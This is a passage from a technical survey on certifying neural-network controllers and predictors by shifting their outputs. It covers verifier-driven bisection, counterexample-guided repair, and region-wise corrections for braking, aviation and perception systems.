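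Verifiers also use constant shifts internally. The *OVERT* algorithm (2021) encloses curved functions between piecewise linear bounds. It moves each upper bound up and each lower bound down by a small ε so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the bounds.

### When is more always safer?

The argument requires a monotonicity condition, which is that if an output y is acceptable in a state x, every larger output must be acceptable there too. The acceptable outputs then start at some threshold r(x) and have no upper limit, so a positive shift cannot turn an acceptable prediction into an unacceptable one.

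Whether the condition holds depends on the safety property as well as the predictor. Braking earlier never makes a collision with an obstacle ahead more likely, but it can make one with a car behind more likely. The KeYmaera X highway proof has a separate theorem, with its own starting condition, for the car behind. If the property covers both collisions, shifting the predicted stopping distance in either direction can be unsafe. The car in a cross-wind had the same problem, since its network must not miss too far in either direction. Such two-sided requirements need other methods.

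Shifting also fails for the highway motion predictor, though less obviously. Suppose the limit on leftward velocity is 1 m/s. The network with a maximum of 2.11 m/s then has a largest violation of 1.11 m/s, and subtracting 1.11 m/s from every output would satisfy the requirement. But it would also push every suggestion to the right, even when there is a vehicle on the right.

In collision-avoidance systems, the output may have no natural order. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) verified networks that score nine possible instructions to a pilot. The system issues the instruction with the highest score. Adding a constant to the score for "climb" would help in some encounters and cause trouble in others. When pilots could take up to three seconds to react, the networks kept reversing their advice, and the computed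 reachable set included near collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer eliminated these near collisions by adding a penalty that blocks a second reversal. The penalty depends on the history of the encounter, so it is not a constant shift, but the proof covers the system with the penalty included.

A shift also changes which states the closed loop visits, so X must contain every input that can occur under the shifted controller, not just those that occurred before the shift. The braking example meets this requirement because braking earlier never takes the speed above 30 m/s.

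### Bias, threshold and limit

Under the shifted rule, the car brakes when d ≤ p(v) + b. An engineer can implement this by adding b to the bias of the network's last layer, which is the constant added to that layer's weighted sum. The engineer can also leave the network unchanged and change the decision threshold, so that the car brakes when d − p(v) falls to b instead of zero. A third option is to require b metres of clearance by treating the obstacle as b metres closer, so that the car brakes when d − b ≤ p(v). The three inequalities are equivalent, so the car behaves the same way in every state and a proof for one version holds for the others.

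The equivalence depends on a few details. If the software multiplies the network's output by a scale factor σ, the last-layer bias has to change by b/σ. If the network ends in a ReLU unit, b has to be added after the ReLU. For example, with z = −5 and b = 3.75, ReLU(z) + b is 3.75, but ReLU(z + b) is 0. For the same reason, the positive offset that Sirman and colleagues added to keep doses above zero works only after the ReLU. If another component also reads the prediction, changing the bias affects that component, while changing the threshold does not.

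The threshold version is common for learned functions that score the safety of a state. The nominal safe set contains the states that score at least zero, and a cautious engineer raises that threshold to δ. Wang and colleagues measure the loss by the volume of the set that remains. Most of the methods they describe for choosing δ from test runs give only a probabilistic guarantee. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), however, uses a constraint solver to prove error bounds for a learned function of this kind at every point in its domain.

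Tightened limits are common in power-grid research. *DeepOPF+* (2020) trains a network to choose generator outputs under limits stricter than the real ones, so that prediction errors do not break the real ones. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) adds a way to find a network size for which the worst violation of the tightened limits is smaller than the amount of tightening. The three operations are no longer the same here, because the limits are tightened before training and the network learns a different function, which may not be the old one plus a constant.

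### Changing biases inside the network

Biases in earlier layers behave differently. The braking predictor has one hidden ReLU unit, with a bias of −15. Raising that bias by 3 gives

p(v) = v + 3·max(0, v − 12).

This also repairs the predictor. Above 12 m/s the shortfall becomes (v − 12)(v − 36)/12, which is never positive for speeds up to 30 m/s. But the prediction does not change below 12 m/s, and it rises by 9 metres above 15 m/s. The car brakes 3 metres early at 6 m/s and 12 metres early at 24 m/s, and on average it brakes 6.2 metres early instead of 5.

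With one hidden unit, an engineer can work this out by hand. In a larger network, the change passes through later weights, some of them negative, and through units that are active only for some inputs. The output may rise in one region and fall in another, so the engineer cannot calculate the new b* from the old one and has to verify the changed network again.

In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) used the constraint solver Z3 to find such changes. They adjusted only the biases because biases are added in the network's equations, which keeps the solver's problem linear, whereas variable weights would multiply other variables. Their test network read handwritten digits with 93.0% accuracy. Z3 found bias changes of at most 0.25 each that made the network read one particular "1" as a "7" while still reading ten other specified images correctly. Accuracy dropped considerably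 on other images of "1" and somewhat on most other digits.

The guarantee covers only those eleven images. Each extra image adds another copy of the network to the solver's problem, so the method cannot cover a continuous range of inputs one example at a time. Papusha and colleagues presented the method partly as a warning, since someone could use it to hide wrong answers in a model that others download. Shifting the output is much cruder, but its effect on every input is known in advance.

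### Shift sizes and costs in practice

Few published case studies add a constant to a predictor's output, prove the result for every input and report how much the constant reduced performance. The nearest examples come from aviation research in Toulouse, much of it connected with Airbus.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) describes a network meant to replace an aircraft simulation that is too heavy to run on board. The simulation has six inputs and one output, which the aircraft compares with a threshold before taking a certain action. An overestimate makes the aircraft take the action less often, but an underestimate could be dangerous.

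Like the table of speed pieces above, the proof divides the input space into boxes. The simulation's output never decreases when an input increases, so its value at a box's top corner is an upper bound for the whole box. The network is trained to have no negative weights, so its output never decreases either, and its value at the bottom corner is a lower bound for the box. Checking that this lower bound is at least the simulation's upper bound in each of the finitely many boxes proves that the network never underestimates the simulation's output anywhere in the domain.

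An ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 (the paper gives no unit), but it overestimated only 65.1% of the 75,000 test points. A network trained on targets all raised by 300 overestimated every test point, with an error of 302.6, but it had no proof. The network with the proof had an error of 309.3. Gauffriau and colleagues consider this error acceptable for the application, although it is more than 90 times the ordinary network's.

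The boxes appear to account for most of that shift. At a bottom corner, the value the network had to reach was on average 262.7 above the simulation's. The ordinary network's largest shortfall may well be far below 300, but a low average error cannot establish that.

*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) applies a constant shift to networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. The method comes from *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, and the constant is the largest underestimate in a calibration set of 181,000 examples. Before shifting, the networks had a mean squared error of 5 to 6 and underestimated more than half the time. Afterwards, the mean squared error was between 94 and 142, which implies shifts of roughly 10 distance units, and at most about one test prediction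 in 100,000 was too low. The network with the lowest error after shifting was trained with a loss that included an estimate of the later shift. Because the shifts are calculated from samples, the method guarantees a small probability of underestimating but doesn't prove that every input is safe from it.

Julian and Kochenderfer's networks for horizontal manoeuvres provably kept aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, provided that both aircraft flew at exactly the assumed turn rates. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerting in the table from which the networks learn, retrained the networks, and could prove safety for turn rates up to 0.2 degrees per second away from the assumed ones. The retrained system alerts more often, so retraining involves the same trade-off as shifting a prediction.

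Ducoffe's slides also include what is needed to compute a verified shift for braking distance. A bound-propagation tool computes a lower bound on the network's prediction minus the reference distance, valid for every input. If that bound is −L, the prediction is never more than L below the reference distance, so adding L to every prediction guarantees that none falls short. The size of L depends on how finely the tool divides the input range, and Ducoffe notes that the bounds can become too loose for networks with many inputs or layers.

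## How is the size of the shift chosen from the verifier's answers?

For the braking predictor, algebra gave the least sufficient shift, b* = 3.75 metres. A network with thousands of weights has no such formula, so an engineer has to find the shift by running a verifier. The best procedure depends on what the verifier returns. Some verifiers return only a verdict, some also compute bounds on the shortfall, and most supply a counterexample when a property fails.

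### Bisection on yes-or-no answers

If the verifier gives only a verdict, the engineer can try a shift b, ask whether p(v) + b ≥ r(v) at every speed from 0 to 30 m/s, and halve the range of candidates each time:

1. Set *low* to 0, where the original predictor failed, and *high* to a shift that the verifier has proved sufficient.
2. Ask the verifier about the midpoint, b = (low + high)/2.
3. If it answers "proved", set high to b. If it returns a counterexample, set low to b.
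4. Repeat until high − low is within the chosen tolerance, then return high.

Suppose the verifier has already proved 8 metres sufficient, and the tolerance is 0.25 metres.

| Call | Trial shift (m) | Answer | Range left for b* (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | proved | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | counterexample | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | counterexample | 3 to 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | counterexample | 3.5 to 4 |
| 5 | 3.75 | proved | 3.5 to 3.75 |

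The procedure returns 3.75, which is exactly b* only because b* happens to be one of the midpoints. From a starting range of 0 to 7 metres, five calls would return 3.94. Each call halves the range, so k calls shrink a width of W to W/2^k, and ten calls would locate b* to within a centimetre. An engineer who has no proved upper end can try 1 metre and keep doubling until a proof succeeds.

Step 3 discards every shift below one that failed, which is valid only if the monotonicity condition holds. The braking rule meets this condition, but it would not if a car behind made every shift above 3.9 metres unsafe. The acceptable shifts would then run from 3.75 to 3.9 metres, and an engineer who tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres would miss them and keep doubling forever. Monotonicity also needs a separate argument if each call is a closed-loop check, because changing the shift changes which states the loop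 visits.

The verifier has proved the returned shift itself, so the result is safe even without monotonicity. Monotonicity only ensures that the returned shift is close to the smallest one.

Bisection suits constraint solvers such as Marabou. In the vancomycin system of Sirman and colleagues, subtracting b from every dose would change the condition to c + κ(f(c) − b) ≤ C_safe. For any fixed b, the condition is still linear in the dose, so each bisection step would be an ordinary Marabou run.

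### Maximising the shortfall

Bisection runs the verifier many times on nearly the same problem. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines verification as minimising, over all permitted inputs, a function that is zero or positive exactly where the property holds. The property holds everywhere if and only if the minimum is at least zero. For the braking predictor, p(v) − r(v) is such a function and its minimum is −b*, so a verifier that computes this minimum finds the shift in one run.

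A branch-and-bound verifier can do this with certified bounds:

1. For each piece of the input range, compute an upper bound on the shortfall that is valid throughout the piece.
2. Compute the actual shortfall at one input in each piece. Let L be the largest shortfall found so far and U the largest upper bound among the current pieces.
3. If U − L is within the tolerance, return U. If not, cut the piece with the largest bound in half and go back to step 1.

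At every stage L ≤ b* ≤ U, so an engineer who runs out of time can stop and use U as a safe shift.

In this example, the verifier uses the crude bound from the previous section, r(v₂) − p(v₁) for speeds between v₁ and v₂, and tests the midpoint of each piece. The first piece is the whole range, with U = 75. Its midpoint is 15 m/s, which happens to be the worst speed, so L is 3.75 from the first test and the remaining cuts only lower U. After 30 cuts there are 31 pieces and U is 3.98. Pieces of equal width would need about 300 cuts to get U below 4. The verifier needs fewer because it cuts finely only where the bound is high. The narrowest pieces, just above 15 m/s, are 0.06 m/s wide, while the widest, at low speeds, are 3.75 m/s wide.

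If the bounds become exact as the pieces shrink, the search ends for any tolerance above zero. For a ReLU network with a linear condition, a verifier that also splits on whether each unit is active reaches the exact answer in finitely many steps.

One optimisation is enough because a constant shift raises the prediction equally everywhere, so the worst input for b = 0 is also the worst for every other b. If the engineer changed the network's weights instead, a different input could become the worst one, and the verifier would have to search again.

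### Learning from counterexamples

Many verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers, and call a verifier that always returns the worst violation optimal. With either kind, the engineer can raise the shift in response to each counterexample:

1. Start with b = 0.
2. Ask the verifier about b. If it answers "proved", return b.
3. If it returns a counterexample v, set b to the shortfall at v and go back to step 2.

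An optimal verifier would return 15 m/s first, and b would reach 3.75 in one update. Suppose instead that an early-exit verifier returns 14 m/s. The shortfall there is 14 · 2/12, so b becomes 2.33. A counterexample at 14.5 m/s raises it to 3.02, one at 14.75 to 3.38, and one at 14.875 to 3.56. If every counterexample halves the distance to 15 m/s, the gap between b and 3.75 roughly halves each time but never closes, and the verifier never returns "proved".

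The shift need not even approach b*. If the counterexamples approached 14.5 m/s from below, b would stay under 3.02 forever, even though each of the verifier's answers would be correct. Boetius and colleagues prove that counterexample-guided repair in general can run forever if the verifier may return any violation.

A small slack η > 0 solves the problem for a constant shift. In step 3, the engineer sets b to the shortfall at v plus η. Three facts then bound the search:

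- A counterexample's shortfall exceeds the current b, so each update raises b by more than η.
- The verifier can find a counterexample only while b is below b*. There are therefore at most b*/η updates, rounded up.
- No shortfall exceeds b*, so the final shift is at most b* + η.

With η = 0.1, the limit is 38 updates, but the search can be much shorter. Counterexamples at 14, 14.5, 14.75 and 14.875 m/s raise b to 2.43, 3.12, 3.48 and 3.66. A speed of 14.94 m/s then satisfies the condition, but 14.97 m/s violates it. This raises b to 3.80, which the verifier proves. The search has taken five updates and overshot by 5 centimetres. With a slack of 1 metre, it would take at most four updates but might overshoot by a metre.

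#### Why repairing a whole network is harder

This argument works because b is a single number that every update raises. Boetius and colleagues study the general problem, in which all the network's weights may change and the goal is to find the best-performing weights that satisfy the property at every input. A program can't handle infinitely many constraints one by one, so each round enforces the property only at the counterexamples found so far and then runs the verifier again. For a constant shift, enforcing the property at those counterexamples means setting the shift to the largest shortfall among them.

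They prove that the method terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons if the verifier returns the worst violation. They also show that it can fail to terminate for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs. They could not determine whether it always terminates for networks with bounded inputs, which are the usual case in control.

In their experiments, early-exit verifiers worked well despite the negative theorem. Repair was consistently faster with an early-exit verifier than with an optimal one, both on networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system and on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Repair with the optimal verifier often took fewer rounds, but each round took longer. Falsifiers, which search for violations but cannot prove that none exist, sped up repair further in some cases.

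#### Only the last answer is a proof

Every shift that produces a counterexample is too small, however many earlier counterexamples it fixes. If an engineer stops after four of the five updates above, b is 3.66 and a car at 15 m/s would still hit the obstacle. Stopping a counterexample search early therefore leaves an unsafe shift, unlike stopping a maximisation early, which leaves a shift that is too large but safe. If a falsifier replaces the verifier and eventually finds no counterexample, the search ends without a proof that the shift is safe.

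### What to do with "unknown"

If the verifier bounds the braking shortfall with the crude formula on pieces 1 m/s wide, it can prove that a shift is large enough only when the shift is at least 6.33 metres. No counterexample exists for shifts above 3.75 metres, so the verifier returns "unknown" for shifts between these two values.

The engineer can treat "unknown" as a failure and accept a larger shift. Bisection from 0 to 8 metres then tests 4, 6, 7, 6.5 and 6.25, and returns 6.5. This shift is safe but 2.75 metres larger than necessary. The final value of low, 6.25, is no longer a lower bound on b*, because the verifier never found a counterexample there. If the engineer separately records the largest shift with a real counterexample, they can see how much a better verifier could still reduce the shift.

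The engineer can also split the range into smaller pieces. Pieces 0.1 m/s wide give a bound of 4.0008 metres, just too large to prove a shift of 4 metres, but the engineer can prove it with pieces 0.05 m/s wide.

Or the engineer can *tighten the bounds*. The crude formula bounds r and p separately, even though both depend on the same speed. On each side of 15 m/s, the shortfall is a quadratic that curves upwards, so its largest value on any piece is at one of the ends. A verifier that used this fact would need only two pieces, 0 to 15 and 15 to 30 m/s, and would compute b* exactly.

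Splitting usually tightens the bounds too, though not always. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how the certified bound changed each time α,β-CROWN split a problem at a ReLU unit. Across five image classifiers, between 96.6% and 99.9% of the splits improved the bound or left it unchanged. The rest loosened it because the tool chooses new slopes for its bounding lines after each split.

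Ren and colleagues use this near-monotonicity to save time. Their tool splits several units at once instead of one at a time, in steps that grow exponentially, until a proof succeeds. It then finds the fewest splits that suffice by binary search, the same method as bisection on b. A second version predicts that number from how fast the bound is rising. On 500 problems, the two versions cut average verification time by 17% to 30%.

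### Early systems without a final proof

Researchers built several loops of this kind between 2017 and 2021. Their running times are mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and the verifiers were slower than today's. Some of the loops ended with a falsifier or a test set, neither of which can prove safety.

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) moved a decision threshold. Their networks take the current state of a system and estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a set time. The network raises an alarm if the number is at least θ, normally 0.5, so lowering θ is equivalent to adding a constant to the output. An earlier version of the idea, on three benchmarks, appears in *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017).

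The threshold was chosen by its effect on 10,000 test states. For a model of a spiking neuron, the original network missed 10 dangerous states. A threshold of 0.32 halved the misses and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A threshold of 0.06 removed all misses but lowered accuracy by 0.37 points because it caused more false alarms. For a quadcopter, a threshold of 0.16 removed all misses and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. For a car's powertrain, a threshold of 0.34 reduced the misses from 33 to 21 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

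A threshold that produces no misses among 10,000 states can still produce misses elsewhere. Even if those states were a fresh random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A verifier run on the same threshold might find one of the remaining misses, and the search would continue.

Phan and colleagues also retrained their networks on missed states. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate states by selection and mutation, to search for states where the network's output was furthest from the truth. For the neuron, the quadcopter and a helicopter, the search found no more misses after 5 to 10 rounds. For the powertrain, it still found about 70 in every round. After 150 rounds, the miss rate had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, but the false-alarm rate had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%.

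A theorem in the 2018 paper states that the retraining loop eventually removes all misses with high probability. It assumes that the network always learns every dangerous state in its training set and that the falsifier always finds a miss if one exists. The second assumption makes the falsifier as powerful as a complete verifier, and achieving that power is the difficult part of the problem. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds and, unlike the slack argument, does not bound the number of rounds before the loop must stop.

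In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) tuned a controller without changing the camera system it relied on. In their braking study, a simulated car approaches traffic cones and has to stop before them without being hit by the car behind. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones. The controller uses this estimate only if the estimate is below a trusted distance, and otherwise slows to a moderate speed.

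The first version trusted estimates up to 25 (the paper gives no unit). The falsifier found runs in which the estimate was below 25 although the cones were much farther away, so the car slowed sharply and the car behind hit it. Ghosh and colleagues added these runs to a simple model of the camera's errors and computed new settings. The next round found only a few failures, all involving a broken-down car that was nearly the same colour as the cones. The final model used 40 counterexamples and gave a trusted distance of 16.5, and the falsifier found no more failures.

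In a second study, on lane keeping, 11 failed runs were enough to tune the controller so that the falsifier found no more failures. The new controller relied much more on the car's heading, which it measured accurately, than on the camera's estimate of its position. None of the original failures had occurred in uniformly random simulations.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a falsifier's failure to find a counterexample does not guarantee safety. This is a greater concern because they model the camera as exact wherever no counterexample has occurred. The trusted distance also fails the monotonicity condition, because the car must avoid collisions both ahead and behind.

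### Early systems that ended with a proof

Other groups used verifiers that could give a sound final answer. Zhao and colleagues trained each controller together with a network marking the boundary of an invariant, and built tolerances into the training to allow for a loose verifier. They started with tolerances of zero, because small ones make training faster, then raised them gradually, retraining after each failed proof. The required tolerance varied across their five systems.

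| System | State variables | Final tolerance on the boundary condition | Average training time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered car | 2 | 0.01 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.02 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 0 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 0.35 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Three-dimensional test system | 3 | 0.15 | 891 | 6,071 |

Although the controllers had only 5 hidden neurons and the boundary networks only 10, verification took up to 100 minutes with a third state variable. The two larger systems also had a requirement on the angle at which the motion crosses the boundary. Unlike the rate of change alone, the angle does not look safer just because the state is changing fast.

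Raising a training tolerance is similar to raising b, except that each retraining produces a different controller with a different boundary. Raising the tolerance after a failed attempt therefore may not lead to success, and the number of attempts has no bound like b*/η. The solver's final proof establishes that the controller is safe.

In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the verifier's reachable set to guide training instead of waiting for a pass-or-fail result. The safety score is minus the size of the overlap when the reachable set overlaps the unsafe states, and the squared distance between the two sets when it doesn't. A second score measures in the same way whether the system reaches a goal. The program changes the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, computes the reachable set each time, and moves the parameters in the direction that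 gives better scores.

In a cruise-control test, a car starts 122 to 124 units behind a slower one and must keep the gap above 120. The method needed about 62 updates to find a controller that the verifier proved safe, while DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning method, took about 13,600. These counts do not compare computing time, because each of the 62 updates involved at least two reachable-set computations. More importantly, although the DDPG controller was safe in 99.8% of 500 simulations, its computed reachable set grew uncontrollably after about ten steps and the verifier returned "unknown".

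Loose bounds can also leave the method with no direction in which to improve. In one case, the overestimate was so large that small parameter changes had no effect on the computed set. Wang and colleagues worked around this by using a neural controller for the first six steps and a linear one after that. On an oscillator, they compared two accuracy settings of the verifier. Training took about 40 steps of 115 seconds each with tighter bounds, and about 55 steps of 86 seconds each with looser bounds. The total times were almost the same, at roughly 77 and 79 minutes.

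On the same oscillator, the verifier proved that one controller was safe whichever starting state it began in, but could not prove that it always reached the goal. The program then split the starting set into smaller and smaller boxes and kept those for which the whole proof succeeded, which made up 60% of the set.

### Finding more useful counterexamples

Recent methods still alternate between training and verification, but they pay more attention to where the counterexamples come from. When an engineer adds a constant to fix a counterexample at one speed, the prediction rises at every speed. Retraining a whole network may instead fix one state and leave its neighbours wrong, so it requires counterexamples that cover the entire region of failures.

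In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark a set of states as safe. The proof succeeds only if every marked state respects the safety limits and the next state is also marked. The program looks for violations by sampling states and fitting many randomised decision trees to the results. The trees identify boxes that together should cover most of the violations. The program draws new states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and retrains the network on those that violate a condition.

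If the procedure finds no violations for a set number of rounds, it calls a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method. The run ends if the verifier returns "proved". If the verifier returns a counterexample, the procedure adds it to the training data. If the answer is inconclusive, training continues. The decision trees only guide the training. The guarantee comes from the verifier's last answer and applies to a learned model of the closed loop.

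To test the value of the boxes, Clement and colleagues replaced them with states drawn uniformly from the whole space and kept everything else the same. For a pendulum with two state variables, the average number of rounds to a proof rose from 1,563 to 1,934. The runs with uniform sampling varied by more than this difference, so the boxes' advantage for the pendulum is uncertain. For a robot arm with six state variables, the boxes led to a proof after 2,129 rounds on average, while uniform sampling had produced none after 5,000. This is probably because failures occupy a smaller share of the space as the number of dimensions grows, so random samples rarely hit them.

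The method was also compared with the usual gradient attack, which starts from a state and moves step by step towards a worse violation. Each reported number is an average over three random starts, and the region is the share of truly safe states that the verified set contains.

| Task | State variables | Region, gradient attack | Time, gradient attack (s) | Region, boxes | Time, boxes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
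| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 | 97.4% | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 | 94.6% | 1,287 |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in 150 minutes | – | 61.6% | 1,729 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 | 45.0% | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 | 69.9% | 1,732 |

The boxes were faster on every task, but times for the gradient attack varied widely between runs, especially on the unicycle and the robot arm, so the exact ratios are unreliable. On the pendulum, the boxes also reduced the number of rounds when α,β-CROWN replaced the original verifier and when the network was twice as wide.

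The cart with a pole is the only task where the boxes led to a slightly smaller region. Its failures have curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly, so many of the sampled states were useless for training. Clement and colleagues suggest using shapes that follow such boundaries more closely.

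## What can be done when no constant shift works?

The searches in the previous section assume that some constant is large enough and that a larger one does no harm. For many controllers no such constant exists, so the engineer has to correct the controller by different amounts in different states, sometimes in states the system passes through long before anything goes wrong.

### Limits on both sides

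Suppose the output must stay between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). A constant b then has to satisfy

l(x) ≤ p(x) + b ≤ u(x) for every x in X.

Subtracting p(x) shows that b must be at least l(x) − p(x) and at most u(x) − p(x) at every input. A sufficient constant therefore exists exactly when

sup (l(x) − p(x)) ≤ inf (u(x) − p(x)),

where "inf" means the smallest value or, if there is no smallest, the value approached from above.

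In the braking example, no constant shift works if the car must also brake no more than 6 metres earlier than necessary. The lower limit is still v²/12, and the upper limit is v²/12 + 6. The shift b must be at least 3.75 to cover the shortfall at 15 m/s, but it can be at most 3 because the predictor already overestimates by 3 metres at 6 and 24 m/s. The predictor's error ranges from 3.75 metres too short to 3 metres too long, so a constant can work only if the rule allows at least 6.75 metres of early braking.

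Two inputs are enough to prove that no constant shift works. Here, 15 m/s rules out every shift below 3.75, and 6 m/s rules out every shift above 3. An engineer searching with a verifier can check whether each counterexample shows that b is too low or too high, update a lower or upper bound on b accordingly, and stop once the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

A constant shift can solve some two-sided problems. The network for the car in a cross-wind must keep its output less than 1.25 from the ideal in either direction. If its error ranges from −0.5 to 1.8, it fails, but subtracting 0.65 from the output brings the error to between −1.15 and 1.15. If the highest and lowest errors differ by 2.5 or more, no constant shift works.

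### No direction that is always safe

A car heading for an obstacle should steer left if it is slightly to the left of the obstacle's centre and right if it is slightly to the right. Let negative outputs mean left, and suppose that the output must be at most −0.3 on the left side and at least 0.3 on the right. A controller that outputs −0.2 on the left and 0.2 on the right steers too weakly on both sides. Correcting this takes a shift of −0.1 or lower on the left and 0.1 or higher on the right. No constant shift does both, so the test above fails. If the car is directly in line with the centre, a sharp turn either way is acceptable but anything in between is not, so the acceptable outputs do not form an interval and the test does not apply.

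In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) study an underwater vehicle for which no constant shift works. The vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and its network outputs a turning angle. Turning further away from the pipe helps near the 10-metre limit but does harm near the 50-metre limit.

Braking is not always the safe choice. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, replay a recorded encounter in which a car slows for a red light while another vehicle pulls into its path from the side. The original driving network braked harder and still collided. A corrected version avoided a collision by about half a metre by speeding up for three periods totalling 2.1 seconds, but adding speed everywhere would be unsafe.

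### Mistakes made many steps earlier

The collision in that encounter happened at 14.1 seconds, but the first correction came at 9.0 seconds. When Guan and Li removed that correction and kept the other two, the car crashed.

The braking example shows why intervening at the last moment is too late. A car at 30 m/s needs 75 metres to stop, so if the gap is 60 metres, a collision is already unavoidable. A check that predicted the car's motion only a tenth of a second ahead would not detect the collision until the gap was about 3 metres.

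In that example, the formula r(v) = v²/12 summarises the whole future in one number, so the engineer can compute a shortfall at the moment of the decision. Often nobody has derived such a formula. The verifier then reports only that the loop may reach an unsafe state after some number of steps, not which earlier output was wrong or by how much.

### Shifting region by region

If l(x) ≤ u(x) at every input, each input has a shift that works, so the engineer can vary the shift with the input. The braking predictor predicts too short a distance only between 12 and 18 m/s. Adding 3.75 metres in that range and nothing elsewhere meets both rules. The car then brakes at most 3.75 metres early within the range and at most 3 metres early outside it.

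The corrected prediction now jumps at 12 and 18 m/s. Suppose that a car speeds up through 12 m/s with a gap of 13 metres. The braking threshold jumps from 12 to 15.75 metres, so the car is already past the point where it should have started braking. It is still safe, because just below 12 m/s its gap exceeded the unshifted prediction, which is sufficient there, and the distance it actually needs does not jump. It brakes at once and has a metre to spare. Once the car starts braking, it holds the brake until it stops, so crossing a boundary as it slows cannot release the brake. Without that rule, a car that began braking at 14 m/s would release the brake at 12 m/s and apply it again shortly afterwards, which is safe but unpleasant.

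Jumps matter more when the output is an action, because the system can switch back and forth across a boundary. Guan and Li use separate thresholds to start and stop their correction. It starts when an estimated safety score falls below 0.3 and a second score indicates that recovery is possible, and continues until the first score exceeds 0.9.

A sloped correction can avoid jumps. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add a separate linear patch cx + d on each region that violates the specification. Because a patch added directly would change the output everywhere, their method, REASSURE, combines it with a small "support network" that is close to zero outside the region. For the braking predictor, adding 0.25v up to 15 m/s and 7.5 − 0.25v above that gives linear patches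 that meet exactly at 15 m/s.

| Change to the predictor | Largest early braking (m) | Average early braking (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 m at every speed | 6.75 | 5.0 |
| 3.75 m between 12 and 18 m/s only | 3.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.25v, then 7.5 − 0.25v | 4.69 | 3.1 |

A loose verifier also does less harm when shifts are regional. With pieces 1 m/s wide, the crude bound from earlier sections gives a constant shift of 6.33 metres, and the car brakes up to 9.33 metres early. If each piece is instead shifted by its own bound (or zero, if the bound is negative), the car never brakes more than 4.92 metres early and both rules hold, which they don't with the constant shift.

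The shifts have to be stored, and a grid with a hundred pieces per input needs a million entries for three inputs. As the pieces shrink, the shifts approach the exact shortfall, and the engineer ends up replacing the predictor with a table of r.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A perception error is hard to correct by region, because the controller does not know which state it is in. Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn a perception contract around. A contract M(x) lists the estimates that a true state x may produce. Its preimage,

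M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)},

lists the true states that could have produced the estimate y. At each step their method computes this set, picks the riskiest state in it that still belongs to the invariant, and passes that state to the controller as if a perfect sensor had measured it. If a camera puts the car ahead at 20 metres but fog means that it could be anywhere from 14 to 23, the controller acts on 14. In clear weather the range might be 19.5 to 20.5, and the correction shrinks to half a metre.

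The controller is safe if the contract holds. The true state is then in the set, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller picks an action that keeps the chosen state in the invariant. By assumption, any action that keeps a riskier state in the invariant also keeps a less risky one there, so the true state stays in the invariant too.

That assumption suits the distance to a car ahead, where harder braking protects every state in the set. It is doubtful for lane keeping, because a car at the left edge of its lane and one at the right edge are equally risky by distance from the centre but need opposite steering. Miao, Darir and Mitra chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error, and the paper does not prove that the resulting function satisfies the assumption.

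The method was tested in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect measurements, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used real perception software. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45. The added caution made those runs take 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect measurements.

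In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the computed set at some point, so the theorem did not apply. The set came from a neural network trained on about 5,000 observations, and on test data it contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. One steering method accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none, although all three methods used the same perception software.

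### ReachECO: finding the step to change

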